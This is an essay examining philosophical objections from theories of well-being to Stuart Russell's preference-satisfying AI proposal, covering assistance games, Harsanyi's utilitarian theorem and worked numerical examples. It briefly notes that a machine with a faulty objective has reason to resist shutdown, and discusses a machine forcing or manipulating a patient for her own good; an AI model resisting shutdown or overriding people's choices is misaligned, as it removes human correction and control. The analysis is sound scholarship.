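# Well-being objections to Stuart Russell's preference-based AI alignment

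## Russell's proposal and the theories of well-being

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want, or in ways that are good for people. These two aims can differ, because people sometimes want things that do them no good. The difference matters for one of the field's best-known proposals, from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. He draws support from the economist John Harsanyi, who defended preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together.

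Philosophers who study well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, have objected to preference-based theories of it. A preference may rest on false beliefs, aim at something that is not good for the person who has it, or result from adapting to hardship or from someone else's influence. These objections apply to far more than Russell's book. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), most approaches to alignment share at least two of four related assumptions. One is that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Another is that a system serving many people should do the same for their aggregate preferences.

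### The three principles

Most AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model: people write down an objective, and the machine optimises it. People can rarely write down everything they care about, however, and a capable machine with a faulty objective has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell would replace the standard model with three principles, which he means as guidance for designers and not as rules to program in:

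1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preference" in a broad sense. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to amount to living it, and then saying which is better or that neither is. A preference ranks whole futures and covers everything the person cares about, including what happens to other people. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) gives the technical version in passing, as a ranking of "lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a gamble, such as a 70 per cent chance of one future and a 30 per cent chance of another.

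Preferences between gambles matter partly because nobody can be sure what an action will lead to, and partly because they show how strong a preference is. Someone equally happy with a middling future or a coin toss between the best and the worst places the middling one halfway between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's ranking of gambles meets a few consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The number is the outcome's utility, and it describes only the person's ranking.

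Russell counts people's choices, inaction, commands and requests as behaviour, and even the objects and institutions they have made. He treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, not as the preferences themselves. A machine that took every chess move at face value would conclude that a player who lost had wanted to lose. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. The machine should learn that the official badly wants his children educated, and look for a way to help that harms nobody. So the proposal does not rest on revealed preference, the preference one would infer from behaviour alone. Russell still links preferences to choices, since he thinks it would probably be meaningless to credit someone with a preference that could make no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical.

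### The assistance game

The formal model behind the principles is the assistance game, which in its simplest form has two players, a person and a robot. The person knows how much each outcome is worth to them. The robot's task is to maximise this value, which it does not know. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares the two to an employer and an employee, except that the robot has no interests of its own.

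The robot starts the game with a probability distribution over what the person might want. The person acts, perhaps partly to teach the robot. The robot then revises its probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected value for the person. Its possible actions include asking a question and waiting for permission.

An example in Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, shows how the teaching works. A woman values paperclips at 49 cents and staples at 51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But a robot is watching and will produce a much larger batch after her. If she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a combined value of $46.92. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, for a combined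 value of $51.00. So she makes one of each. A robot that assumed her choice simply reflected her tastes would wrongly conclude that she values one of each more than two staples.

The robot's deference follows from the same arithmetic. In Russell's main example, a robot called Robbie can book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely for how much the booking is worth to her, so the average is +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also propose the booking and let Harriet veto it. There is a 40 per cent chance that she vetoes it, for a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she accepts it, for an average value of +30. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because Harriet can veto a booking that would be bad for her.

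The result holds for any probability distribution. If u is the value of the action to Harriet, acting at once is worth the average of u over all cases, while deferring is worth the same average with every negative u replaced by zero. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is better unless Robbie is certain that Harriet would not object.

This proof assumes that Harriet knows what she wants and acts on it. Russell relaxes the assumption and finds that Robbie should defer less the more erratic she is. For example, a self-driving car should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the motorway. Robbie can also go wrong by ruling out Harriet's true preference. If she values paperclips at 12 cents and Robbie has excluded any value below 25 cents, it will grow more confident that the value is 25 cents and eventually stop asking her.

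### What Russell takes from Harsanyi

An AI assistant that serves one person can do a lot of harm to others. Russell imagines a loyal machine that saves its owner's anniversary dinner by delaying the plane of the official she was due to meet. A machine that affects many people needs a way to weigh their preferences against one another, and Russell draws on Harsanyi to do this.

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, begins with a test for whether a judgement is a moral one. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement he would have to choose between capitalism and socialism as if he had an equal chance of occupying every position in either society. With n positions, each has probability 1/n, and a rational chooser picks the society with the higher expected utility:

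(U₁ + U₂ + ... + Uₙ) / n

John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of occupying any position in the one they chose. He argued that this person should choose the society with the highest average utility. Suppose one society has two positions with utilities 10 and 2, and another has two positions at 5 each. The averages are 6 and 5, so the chooser takes the first. The political philosopher John Rawls used almost the same thought experiment but ranked societies by their worst position, which favours the second. Harsanyi thought that rule irrational. His own formula requires comparing one person's utility with another's, which he thought people do by imagining themselves in someone else's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances.

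Harsanyi's other argument needs weaker assumptions. It distinguishes a person's everyday preferences, which favour family and friends, from the moral preferences that the same person has when taking an impartial view. There are three axioms:

- Individual rationality: each person's own preferences meet the consistency conditions for expected utility.
- Rationality of moral preferences: the moral preferences of whoever is making the judgement meet them too.
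- Pareto: if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally preferable.

From these Harsanyi derived that the moral ranking must take the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + ... + aₙUₙ

where W is the moral value of an outcome, each U is one person's utility, and each a is a positive weight. A further axiom, that the ranking treat everyone alike, makes the weights equal.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem with two people and some fruit, and it is easy to put numbers to their example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann would as soon have an apple as an 80 per cent chance of a banana and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut, so an apple has utility 0.8 for her. By the same test a strawberry has utility 0.6 for Bob. On the moral scale, let bananas for both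 count as 1, coconuts for both as 0, and a banana for either one with a coconut for the other as 0.5. How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry? Call the answer x, and compare two coin tosses:

- Toss 1: on heads Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry; on tails both get coconuts. Its moral value is 0.5x.
- Toss 2: on heads Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut, worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4; on tails Bob gets the strawberry and Ann a coconut, worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Its moral value is the average, 0.35.

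Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the tosses. In the version of the Pareto axiom that Russell cites, an agent acting for people who are all indifferent should be indifferent too. The agent's utilities for the two tosses must therefore be equal, so 0.5x = 0.35, where x is its utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. This gives x = 0.7, which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6. Giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut scores lower, at 0.5. The ranking depends on the weights, however. With weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob, the banana and coconut score 0.9, and the apple and strawberry score 0.78.

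Russell adds a correction to the theorem, which assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the future. His work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai shows that when beliefs differ, each person's weight has to shift over time in proportion to how well that person's predictions turn out.

Russell also adopts Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for a person, Harsanyi writes, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He reached this view by rejecting two alternatives. Nineteenth-century utilitarians had measured a person's good by pleasure, but someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and Harsanyi saw no reason for a moral theory to assume that people only ever pursue their own pleasure. G. E. Moore had measured it by mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship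 or the appreciation of art, but Harsanyi found the criteria for identifying such states hopelessly unclear. He allowed that a person can want something that is bad for him, but only in the sense that the want conflicts with his own deeper preferences, so he used informed preferences in the formula instead of actual ones. Russell quotes the principle with approval and concludes that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to prefer.

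### Four accounts of well-being

Preference autonomy is a claim about what is good for someone, and philosophers disagree about that. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define a person's well-being as what is good for them non-instrumentally, or for its own sake. Money, by contrast, is good for most people only because of what it buys.

Clara, a hypothetical woman, has lived for twenty years in a strict religious order. She is often cold, hungry and low in spirits. Above all, she wants to keep the order's rule until she dies, and she will. She has close friends there. She joined, and stays, because she believes the founder worked miracles. The founder faked them, and if Clara knew this, she would want to leave.

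On the hedonist account, well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, so Clara's life is going badly. On the desire account, well-being consists in getting what one wants, so her life is going well, because she has what she wants most. On the informed-desire account, well-being consists in getting what one would want if one were informed and thinking clearly. By that standard her life is going badly, but not because of the cold and hunger. On the objective-list account, some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Clara has friendship, but her health is poor and she is deceived about what she has built her life on, so the verdict is mixed and depends on how much each item counts.

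### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem cannot settle which of these accounts is right because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, it assumes nothing about the nature of well-being. In Harsanyi's version, each U ranks outcomes by what a person prefers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in restating the theorem so that each U ranks outcomes by how good they are for the person. The proof works for both versions because it shows how to combine the numbers regardless of what they measure.

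Even if utility always rises with well-being, it may not rise in proportion to it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit this objection to the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with well-being of 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have a total of about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Maximising total utility would not maximise total well-being.

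The objections to Russell go deeper, because they question whether utility tracks a person's good at all. Russell's own notes contain a formula in which it does not. He writes the utility of a person called Alice as

U_A = w_A + C × w_B

where w_A is Alice's own well-being, w_B is Bob's, and C is how much she cares about Bob. Let C be 0.5. A future with Alice at 6 and Bob at 2 has utility 7 for Alice, and a future with Alice at 5 and Bob at 6 has utility 8. She prefers the second, in which she is worse off. A machine that brings it about has done what she wanted, and few people would blame it, but it has not raised her well-being.

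Preference autonomy would close the gap, since if a person's preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, then U measures the person's good. But Harsanyi argued for that premise separately, and it is the one his critics reject. Russell comes close to making it true by definition in his slides, where he calls machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. By that definition, a machine that helps Clara stay in the order benefits her if she prefers to stay. On three of the four accounts, however, its help may not make her better off.

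## The informed-desire objection

A machine that helped Clara stay in her religious order would be satisfying a preference based on her mistaken belief in the founder's miracles. The informed-desire objection generalises from cases like hers. People often choose badly because they lack information, reason poorly or cannot resist an urge, and satisfying their actual preferences can then harm them.

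In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, raises the objection against machines that follow revealed preferences. He cites the paper that introduced the assistance game as an example of this approach. He points out that people choose things that harm them, sometimes because they do not know the effects or are addicted. Some people want to hurt themselves. Others want to hurt or control someone else, and a machine that counted every preference automatically would help them do it. Preferences can also adapt to deprivation. Finally, choices are incomplete data, because they show little about what people would want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

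Gabriel also mentions hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to near-term rewards. In a simple model, a reward of size V that is D days away feels worth V/(1 + D). Someone offered 50 today or 100 in three days compares 50 with 100/4 = 25 and takes the 50. If the same person chooses a month in advance, they compare 50/31, about 1.6, with 100/34, about 2.9, and choose the 100. A machine that watched both choices would infer two opposite preferences.

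Chatbots already face a version of the problem, because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that users may prefer flattery over truth, or a quick answer over real understanding.

### Harsanyi's informed preferences

Harsanyi accepted much of this objection. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, and drug B does almost nothing for his type of pneumonia, but Ron wrongly believes that B is best. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi used informed preferences in his formula. The standard still comes from Ron, because his own wish to recover makes A better for him.

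Addiction is a harder case because an addict may know all the facts, including that the drug weakens his control over his life and may ruin his health and family. He also enjoys the drug and dreads withdrawal. For Harsanyi, the only way to settle what is good for him is to ask what he concludes after careful thought. If he decides to quit and seeks medical help, quitting is his real preference even if he keeps giving in, but the same holds for continuing if he decides after equally careful thought that he is better off that way. Harsanyi expected most dying patients to choose strong painkillers, but noted that Freud refused them during his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

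Harsanyi also excluded what he called spurious preferences. Some come from compulsion, as when someone with a neurosis washes their hands dozens of times a day, and others from self-deception, as when people talk themselves into tastes they consider sophisticated. More information may not remove either kind, so Harsanyi's standard required more than knowledge. He also acknowledged that an informed preference is a theoretical construct, which an observer has to infer because nobody can observe it directly.

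### Russell's reply

Russell's main answer, which he also gives about the losing chess player, is that his machines treat people's behaviour only as evidence of what they want. In a 2019 interview, he made the same point about Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo because he could not calculate the winning moves. Russell adds that people are short-sighted and weak-willed, and that they lose their tempers and regret it. A machine therefore needs a model of how people make mistakes before it can infer what they want from what they do.

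This answers the objection as it applies to revealed preference. Russell's definition of a preference also corrects for some false beliefs, as Harsanyi's does. If Ron watched two films of his future, one for each drug, he would see himself recover in the first and stay ill in the second. He would choose the first, whatever he now believes about the drugs. In the same interview, Russell says he does not know his own preference about durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, because he has never tried it. That makes sense only if his preference is something he would discover by tasting the fruit. In theory, then, preferences as Russell defines them seem close to informed ones.

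The machine still has to find out what a person's preferences are. Russell considers the possibility that Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every chess game he played but always chose the wrong moves for losing, and that even his delight at winning was a mistake. This Kasparov would behave exactly like the real one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about how rational the person is. Russell replies that it is enough to make a weak assumption he calls minimal rationality, which is that people will generally make the right choice when it is obvious. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. If a player resigned every time he could deliver checkmate in one move, it would be meaningless to say that he wanted to win.

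### Two explanations of Ron's choice

Ron's case makes it possible to test this reply with numbers. The example is invented and is not Russell's own. Ron asks for drug B, and a machine considers two explanations:

- Ron wants to recover. Recovery is worth 1 to him and staying ill is worth 0. He believes that B offers a 90 per cent chance of recovery and A a 10 per cent chance, so B has an expected utility of 0.9 for him and A has 0.1.
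- Ron wants B for its own sake. Having B is worth 0.9 to him and having A is worth 0.1, whatever happens to his health.

Suppose that people usually choose the option with the higher expected utility but sometimes slip. A common way to model this is to make the probability of each choice proportional to exp(5 × expected utility). The 5 sets how reliable the person is, and with 0 in its place they would choose at random. The gap in utility is 0.8 under both explanations, so both predict that Ron will choose B with probability

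1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.8)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.982

By Bayes' rule, a choice that two explanations predict equally well is not evidence for one over the other. If the machine starts with even odds, it still has even odds after Ron asks for B, even if he asks a hundred times.

Now the machine tells Ron that he has the drugs the wrong way round, and he believes it. If he wants to recover, he will switch to A with probability 0.982. If he wants B for its own sake, he will switch with probability 0.018. He switches, and the probability that he wants to recover becomes

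(0.5 × 0.982) / (0.5 × 0.982 + 0.5 × 0.018) = 0.982

So giving Ron the facts helps him and shows the machine what he wants. This supports Russell's approach, because his machines can communicate with people as well as watch them. The machine also has a reason to inform Ron instead of quietly swapping his medicine.

The result depends on Ron believing what the machine tells him. If he still asked for B, the machine would calculate a probability of only 0.018 that he wanted to recover, but he might want to recover and distrust the machine. The machine would have to include that possibility from the start. The even odds are also artificial, because hardly anyone wants a useless drug for its own sake. A well-designed machine would begin by strongly favouring the explanation that Ron wants to recover. It would be relying on what it knew about other people, however, because Ron's initial choice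 of B is not evidence for either explanation.

Information would help less in another of Harsanyi's examples, where Jack, a heavy smoker, already knows the risks. He has decided to quit and has asked a doctor for help, but he can seldom resist lighting up. Harsanyi distinguishes three ways one desire can be stronger than another. A person may feel it more intensely, act on it more often, or prefer to satisfy it over the other. Jack acts on his desire to smoke and may feel it more intensely, but he would rather satisfy his desire to quit. Harsanyi holds that only this last fact shows Jack's preference.

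Minimal rationality seems to give the opposite answer. Jack needs no calculation to decide whether to take a cigarette, and he takes it. Russell can reply that smoking shows weakness of will, and that asking a doctor for help is behaviour too. But the machine then has to distinguish the actions that reflect Jack's preference from those that reflect his addiction. If it simply counted his actions, it would conclude that he prefers to smoke.

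### Where the corrections come from

Gabriel partly supports using informed preferences because, as Harsanyi also argued, they would spare people many errors. But he points out that a machine would have to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences it observes, and so could no longer rely on observation alone. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and when an urge counts as a compulsion. The filter also wouldn't remove every harmful preference. As Gabriel notes, the philosopher David Hume held that a fully informed person who reasons well about means could still have any end, including self-harm. Gabriel therefore thinks AI systems may need further limits, such as a concern for people's objective interests.

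The philosopher David Enoch questioned whether a theory that bases a person's good on their desires can justify correcting those desires. If a watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and nobody would have a reason to fix the watch. Enoch argued that correcting desires likewise makes sense only if what is good for someone does not depend on their desires.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of a taste test. Someone who wants to know their favourite ice cream should rinse their mouth between flavours, so that one does not affect the taste of the next. Rinsing lets them taste each flavour accurately, and their liking still decides which is best. Information similarly lets people's desires respond to what an option is really like. This is a good answer for Ron and Clara, who are wrong about what they are choosing. It does less to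 justify Harsanyi's exclusion of compulsions, since a compulsive hand-washer may know exactly what washing is like.

### How much information is enough

Ron needs only a few facts to choose between two drugs, but choosing between whole lives takes far more knowledge. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) traces how philosophers kept adding conditions for a desire to count as informed. The person must know about the option and its effects, then about the alternatives, and must be able to understand it all. They must also have experienced the options, because knowing the facts about two films does not tell someone how the films would affect them. A person who meets all these conditions may have little in common with the original. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's wish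 to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

The philosopher Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, the labourer's good is what his informed self would want him to want, given his actual situation. But Shemmer points out that advisers need a standard for their advice. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often without that making it good for the neighbour. One could require the informed self to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

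The philosopher David Sobel, who later defended the use of informed desires against Enoch, argued against the most demanding version in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), calling it "unworkable". An essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, sets out his reasons. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser might live each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life among many others is unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. The adviser's verdict could also change over time, with no obvious reason to prefer the verdict at one time to the verdict at another. And after such a rich existence, the adviser might see the person's ordinary life much as someone might see their own life after severe brain damage,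 and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati made two related arguments in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) reviewed. First, what is good for someone must connect with what they care about, and an adviser may care about different things. For example, a blunt woman's adviser must feel for her friends to understand how her remarks hurt them. If the woman has no such empathy, she may see no reason to follow the advice, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order it merely because an imaginary version of them loves it. Second, it takes a certain sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathy for others, and another sort to appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. Rosati doubted that anyone who could fully appreciate both would have enough personality left to prefer one.

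Norlin replies that these arguments apply only when "full information" means everything there is to know. They may not apply to a theory that asks what someone would want if they knew as much as they could. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, observes that the argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake, and that a theory could drop this requirement. The LessWrong essay adds that a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, but a method for finding it can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

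These replies help Russell's machine, which needs only probabilities, more than they help his definition. Someone who could watch films of two lives so detailed that watching them amounted to living them would be much like Sobel's adviser. If nobody could rank the two lives from that position, there would be no preference between them for the machine to estimate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof also requires that a person can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them. People can easily compare drugs for pneumonia, but they may not be able to compare a life in a religious order with a life outside it.

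### Refusing treatment out of fear

In *Humanity Compatible* (2023), the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows the treatment would be best for her overall. Wright argues that an account based on preferences has to treat the refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. On the Kantian view Wright favours, the patient is acting irrationally and knows it.

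Russell can describe the case in nearly the same way, since he lists emotion and weakness of will among the causes of irrational behaviour. But this makes Wright's next worry more serious. A machine that blames the patient's refusal on fear may decide that she really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. In Russell's analysis, a robot should defer less to a person who chooses erratically.

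Russell's broad notion of preference gives her some protection, because she can rank a future in which she agrees to the treatment differently from one in which someone forces it on her. Suppose the treatment has a value of 10 for her and being forced has a value of −15. Forcing her then has a total value of −5, so the machine will leave her alone or try to calm her fear. If being forced has a value of only −6, the total is 4, and the machine will force her unless it can find something better, such as persuading her. So whether the machine acts paternalistically, overriding her choice for her own good, depends on how much she minds being forced.

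Wright anticipates part of this answer. Even if the patient strongly objected to manipulation, Wright thinks the machine would at best treat her like a child who will not take her medicine. It would help her overcome her fear so that she accepted the treatment, and would value her consent only insofar as it contributed to her overall good. Wright's alternative would respect her refusal first and then offer to help with the fear. The two machines might often do the same thing, but they would act differently when the patient refuses and does not much mind being overruled.

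### Preferences about other people's lives

Even if a machine could find out exactly what someone would want if they were informed and thinking clearly, many of those preferences would not be about that person's own life. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease. Parfit sympathises and wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. Parfit's desire has come true, and it rested on no mistake, but it is hard to believe that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better.

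*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* describes a related problem for theories that count all of a person's informed desires towards their well-being.

As this 2011 paper explains, a voluntary act is the one the person most wants to do. If the person is also well informed, an informed-desire theory of well-being implies that the act is in their best interest. A soldier who knowingly dies to save others would then have made no sacrifice.

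Counting every preference also distorts the total when a machine serves several people. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made this objection to Harsanyi, and Russell's formula for Alice and Bob shows how it works. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus half of Bob's, and suppose that Bob cares only about himself. Adding the two utilities gives

(w_A + 0.5 × w_B) + w_B = w_A + 1.5 × w_B

Bob's well-being counts one and a half times because Alice cares about him. If a machine can raise Alice's well-being by 10 or Bob's by 8, the totals rise by 10 and 12, so it helps Bob, even though helping Alice would produce more well-being. The well-being of someone with no friends would count only once. Ng accepted that any happiness Alice feels when Bob does well should count, but it is already part of w_A. His well-being is counted twice only when her further concern for him is included. Ng concluded that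 Harsanyi's own reasons for correcting actual preferences lead to happiness as the final standard.

The usual solution is to count only preferences about a person's own life. Sobel notes that philosophers have struggled to say which preferences these are. Russell could not simply apply the restriction to his machines, because they would then ignore what parents want for their children. He could keep the machine's objective and use the narrower set only to measure well-being, but the machine would still need a way to tell which preferences belong in that set. The official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education wants them to do well for their own sake, and his life as a father probably goes better if they do. A machine could learn from his behaviour how strongly he wants this, but not how much of the desire is about his own life.

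## The objective-list objection

Correcting false beliefs does not help someone who has none. John Rawls made famous the example of a man who spends his life counting blades of grass. In Gabriel's version, the counting harms the man's health and relationships. Suppose he knows every relevant fact, remembers having close friends and interesting work, and is still content to count and would rather do so. His life is going very well on the informed-desire account, but on the objective-list account he is worse off for lacking friendship, health and most of the knowledge worth having, even though he does not mind.

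Suppose he has a sister who is just as content and also has everything she wants. She has friends, good health and work she does well. On an account based on preferences, the two lives must be equally good. Yet a parent choosing one of them for a newborn child would hardly be indifferent. The child would be equally satisfied either way, so something other than satisfaction must explain the choice.

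A defender of preferences can reply that readers do not believe the man is content, or that they are judging how admirable his life is rather than how good it is for him. The first reply is somewhat convincing, because such a person is hard to imagine. The second is less convincing, because the parent is choosing for the child's sake.

### Harsanyi on substantive goods

Harsanyi says in a note that the more pointless someone's behaviour looks, the more likely it is that a psychological disturbance explains it, and he is sure that one explains the grass-counter's. The preference would then be spurious, like the compulsive hand-washer's. That is a reasonable guess about a real person who counted grass all day. But the man in the example feels no compulsion and does not wish he were different, so by Harsanyi's own test counting grass is good for him.

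Harsanyi's main argument is a reply to the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who held that a person's well-being depends on "substantive goods" such as friendship and knowledge. According to Scanlon, people want these things because they recognize them as good, and wanting them is not what makes them good. Harsanyi disagrees. He argues that friendship would have no intrinsic value for creatures that neither wanted company nor could enjoy it, even if they knew that others could be useful to them. He complains that Scanlon never explains what makes substantive goods good, and says the obvious explanation is that nearly everyone desires them. His own list of these shared desires includes health, security, freedom, suitable work, love, friendship, children, knowledge, beauty and worthwhile accomplishments.

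The example of the solitary creatures shows that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, but not that it depends on what each individual wants. An objective-list theorist can hold that friendship is good for all human beings, including the few who do not want it. Harsanyi himself traces people's shared desires to a common human nature and common psychological needs, and someone might have one of these needs without the matching desire.

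In practice the two views would often agree. If most knowledgeable people value something and one person has no interest in it, Harsanyi would assume that this person lacks information, or has some special disability that prevents them from benefiting. The disagreement is about people who are informed, able to benefit and still uninterested.

Some of Harsanyi's remarks seem to rely on a standard other than preference. He writes that people who centre their lives on making money or keeping fit may push aside activities with much greater intrinsic value. This is consistent with his theory, because he adds that they are acting against their own informed preferences. He also writes that Socrates' scholarly values are presumably far superior to those of a fool who cares only for pleasure. That is harder to reconcile with his theory, unless the fool would prefer Socrates' values if he were informed,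 and Harsanyi does not argue that he would.

### Tasioulas on engagement and plural goods

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, makes this objection to Russell by name in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He writes that Russell "appears to take it as axiomatic" that the right act is the one that best fulfils human preferences, which reduces ethics to prediction and optimisation. Tasioulas thinks ethics should also address what people's preferences ought to be, a question he says Russell reaches only in the last few pages of his book.

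The charge is partly fair. Russell relies on Harsanyi, who did argue for preference autonomy, but only by rejecting two alternatives, pleasure and Moore's valuable mental states. Health and friendship are not mental states, so the argument does not rule out an objective list that includes them. Harsanyi's complaint that Moore's criteria were unclear does apply to such a list, because it also needs some test for what belongs on it.

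Tasioulas names achievement, understanding, friendship and play as elements of well-being. He objects to any theory that equates well-being with an end state, whether pleasure or satisfied preferences, because a person could reach that state passively, for example if a government put a happiness drug in the water supply. In his view, well-being consists mainly in successful engagement with valuable pursuits. He therefore doubts that a basic income could make up for the loss of work to automation, unless people found art, friendship, play or religion as fulfilling as their jobs.

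Russell can accept part of this objection. Preferences in his sense cover whole futures, so a novelist can prefer writing her book to having a machine write it. But if she would happily hand the work over, her preferences give no reason for the machine not to write the book, even though on Tasioulas's account she may lose something.

Engagement also helps explain why some goods do little for a person who doesn't care about them. Harsanyi observes that friendship with even a very fine person is worth little to someone who shares none of that person's interests. Tasioulas can agree, because such a friendship would involve little engagement. The grass-counter has the opposite problem, since he is fully engaged in something worthless.

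Another compromise would count a good only if the person wants it, without making its value depend on how much they want it. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams point out the odd result that something could be highly valuable as long as a person wanted it very slightly, and worthless once the desire disappeared. Engagement avoids this sudden drop if its contribution to well-being fades gradually.

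Tasioulas also holds that values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. For someone choosing a career, neither teaching nor surgery may be better. This is different from a tie, as some invented numbers show. Score each career for understanding and achievement, and call one career better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one:

| Career | Understanding | Achievement |
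|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 6 | 4 |
| Teaching at a better school | 6 | 5 |
| Surgery | 4 | 7 |

Teaching at the better school is better than ordinary teaching, but neither teaching job is better or worse than surgery. Giving each career a single utility number cannot represent this ranking. Ordinary teaching and surgery would need the same number, and teaching at the better school a higher one, which would make it better than surgery too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists partial rankings and utilities made up of several numbers among its alternatives to a single utility function.

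Incommensurability also gives a reason for leaving decisions to people that differs from Russell's. In his hotel example, Robbie defers to Harriet because she knows what she wants and Robbie doesn't, so the reason disappears once Robbie has learned her preferences. Tasioulas argues that people should choose between incommensurable options themselves because they express and develop their characters by choosing, a reason that would remain however much a machine knew about them.

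This answers one of Harsanyi's objections to objective standards. He imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. Harsanyi says it would be wrong to tell Peter that he made a mistake because mathematics has more intrinsic value, when Peter has no wish to choose by that criterion. On Tasioulas's view, both careers can be worth choosing without either being best, so he does not have to tell Peter that he made a mistake.

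### Gabriel on interests and fair principles

Gabriel considers the argument that spending one's life counting grass is irrational because the goal is worthless, but he thinks philosophers disagree too much about which goals are rational. He finds more agreement about well-being, and says most accounts include health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. A machine that promoted these interests would not help people harm themselves and would be less likely to help them harm others. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, he calls well-being "a good proximate goal".

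The agreement may be limited. Harsanyi's list includes having children and Gabriel's does not, and people who accept the same list can still weigh its items differently. Harsanyi complains that Scanlon's theory gives no way to tell which of two bundles of goods is more valuable. Russell's machines would learn the weights from each person, so they could serve one person who puts work before family and another who does the reverse.

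Gabriel does not defend an objective list as the final goal of alignment. Stealing may be in someone's interest, he notes, and scapegoating an innocent person may be in a society's interest, but both can be wrong. A theory of interests also does not say how to share benefits fairly, whether to count animals and future people, or whether nature has value of its own. Gabriel therefore turns to moral principles, and asks how to choose them fairly when reasonable people disagree. He considers three methods:

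- looking for principles that different cultures already accept for their own reasons, such as human rights;
- asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society;
- combining people's views through voting and public discussion.

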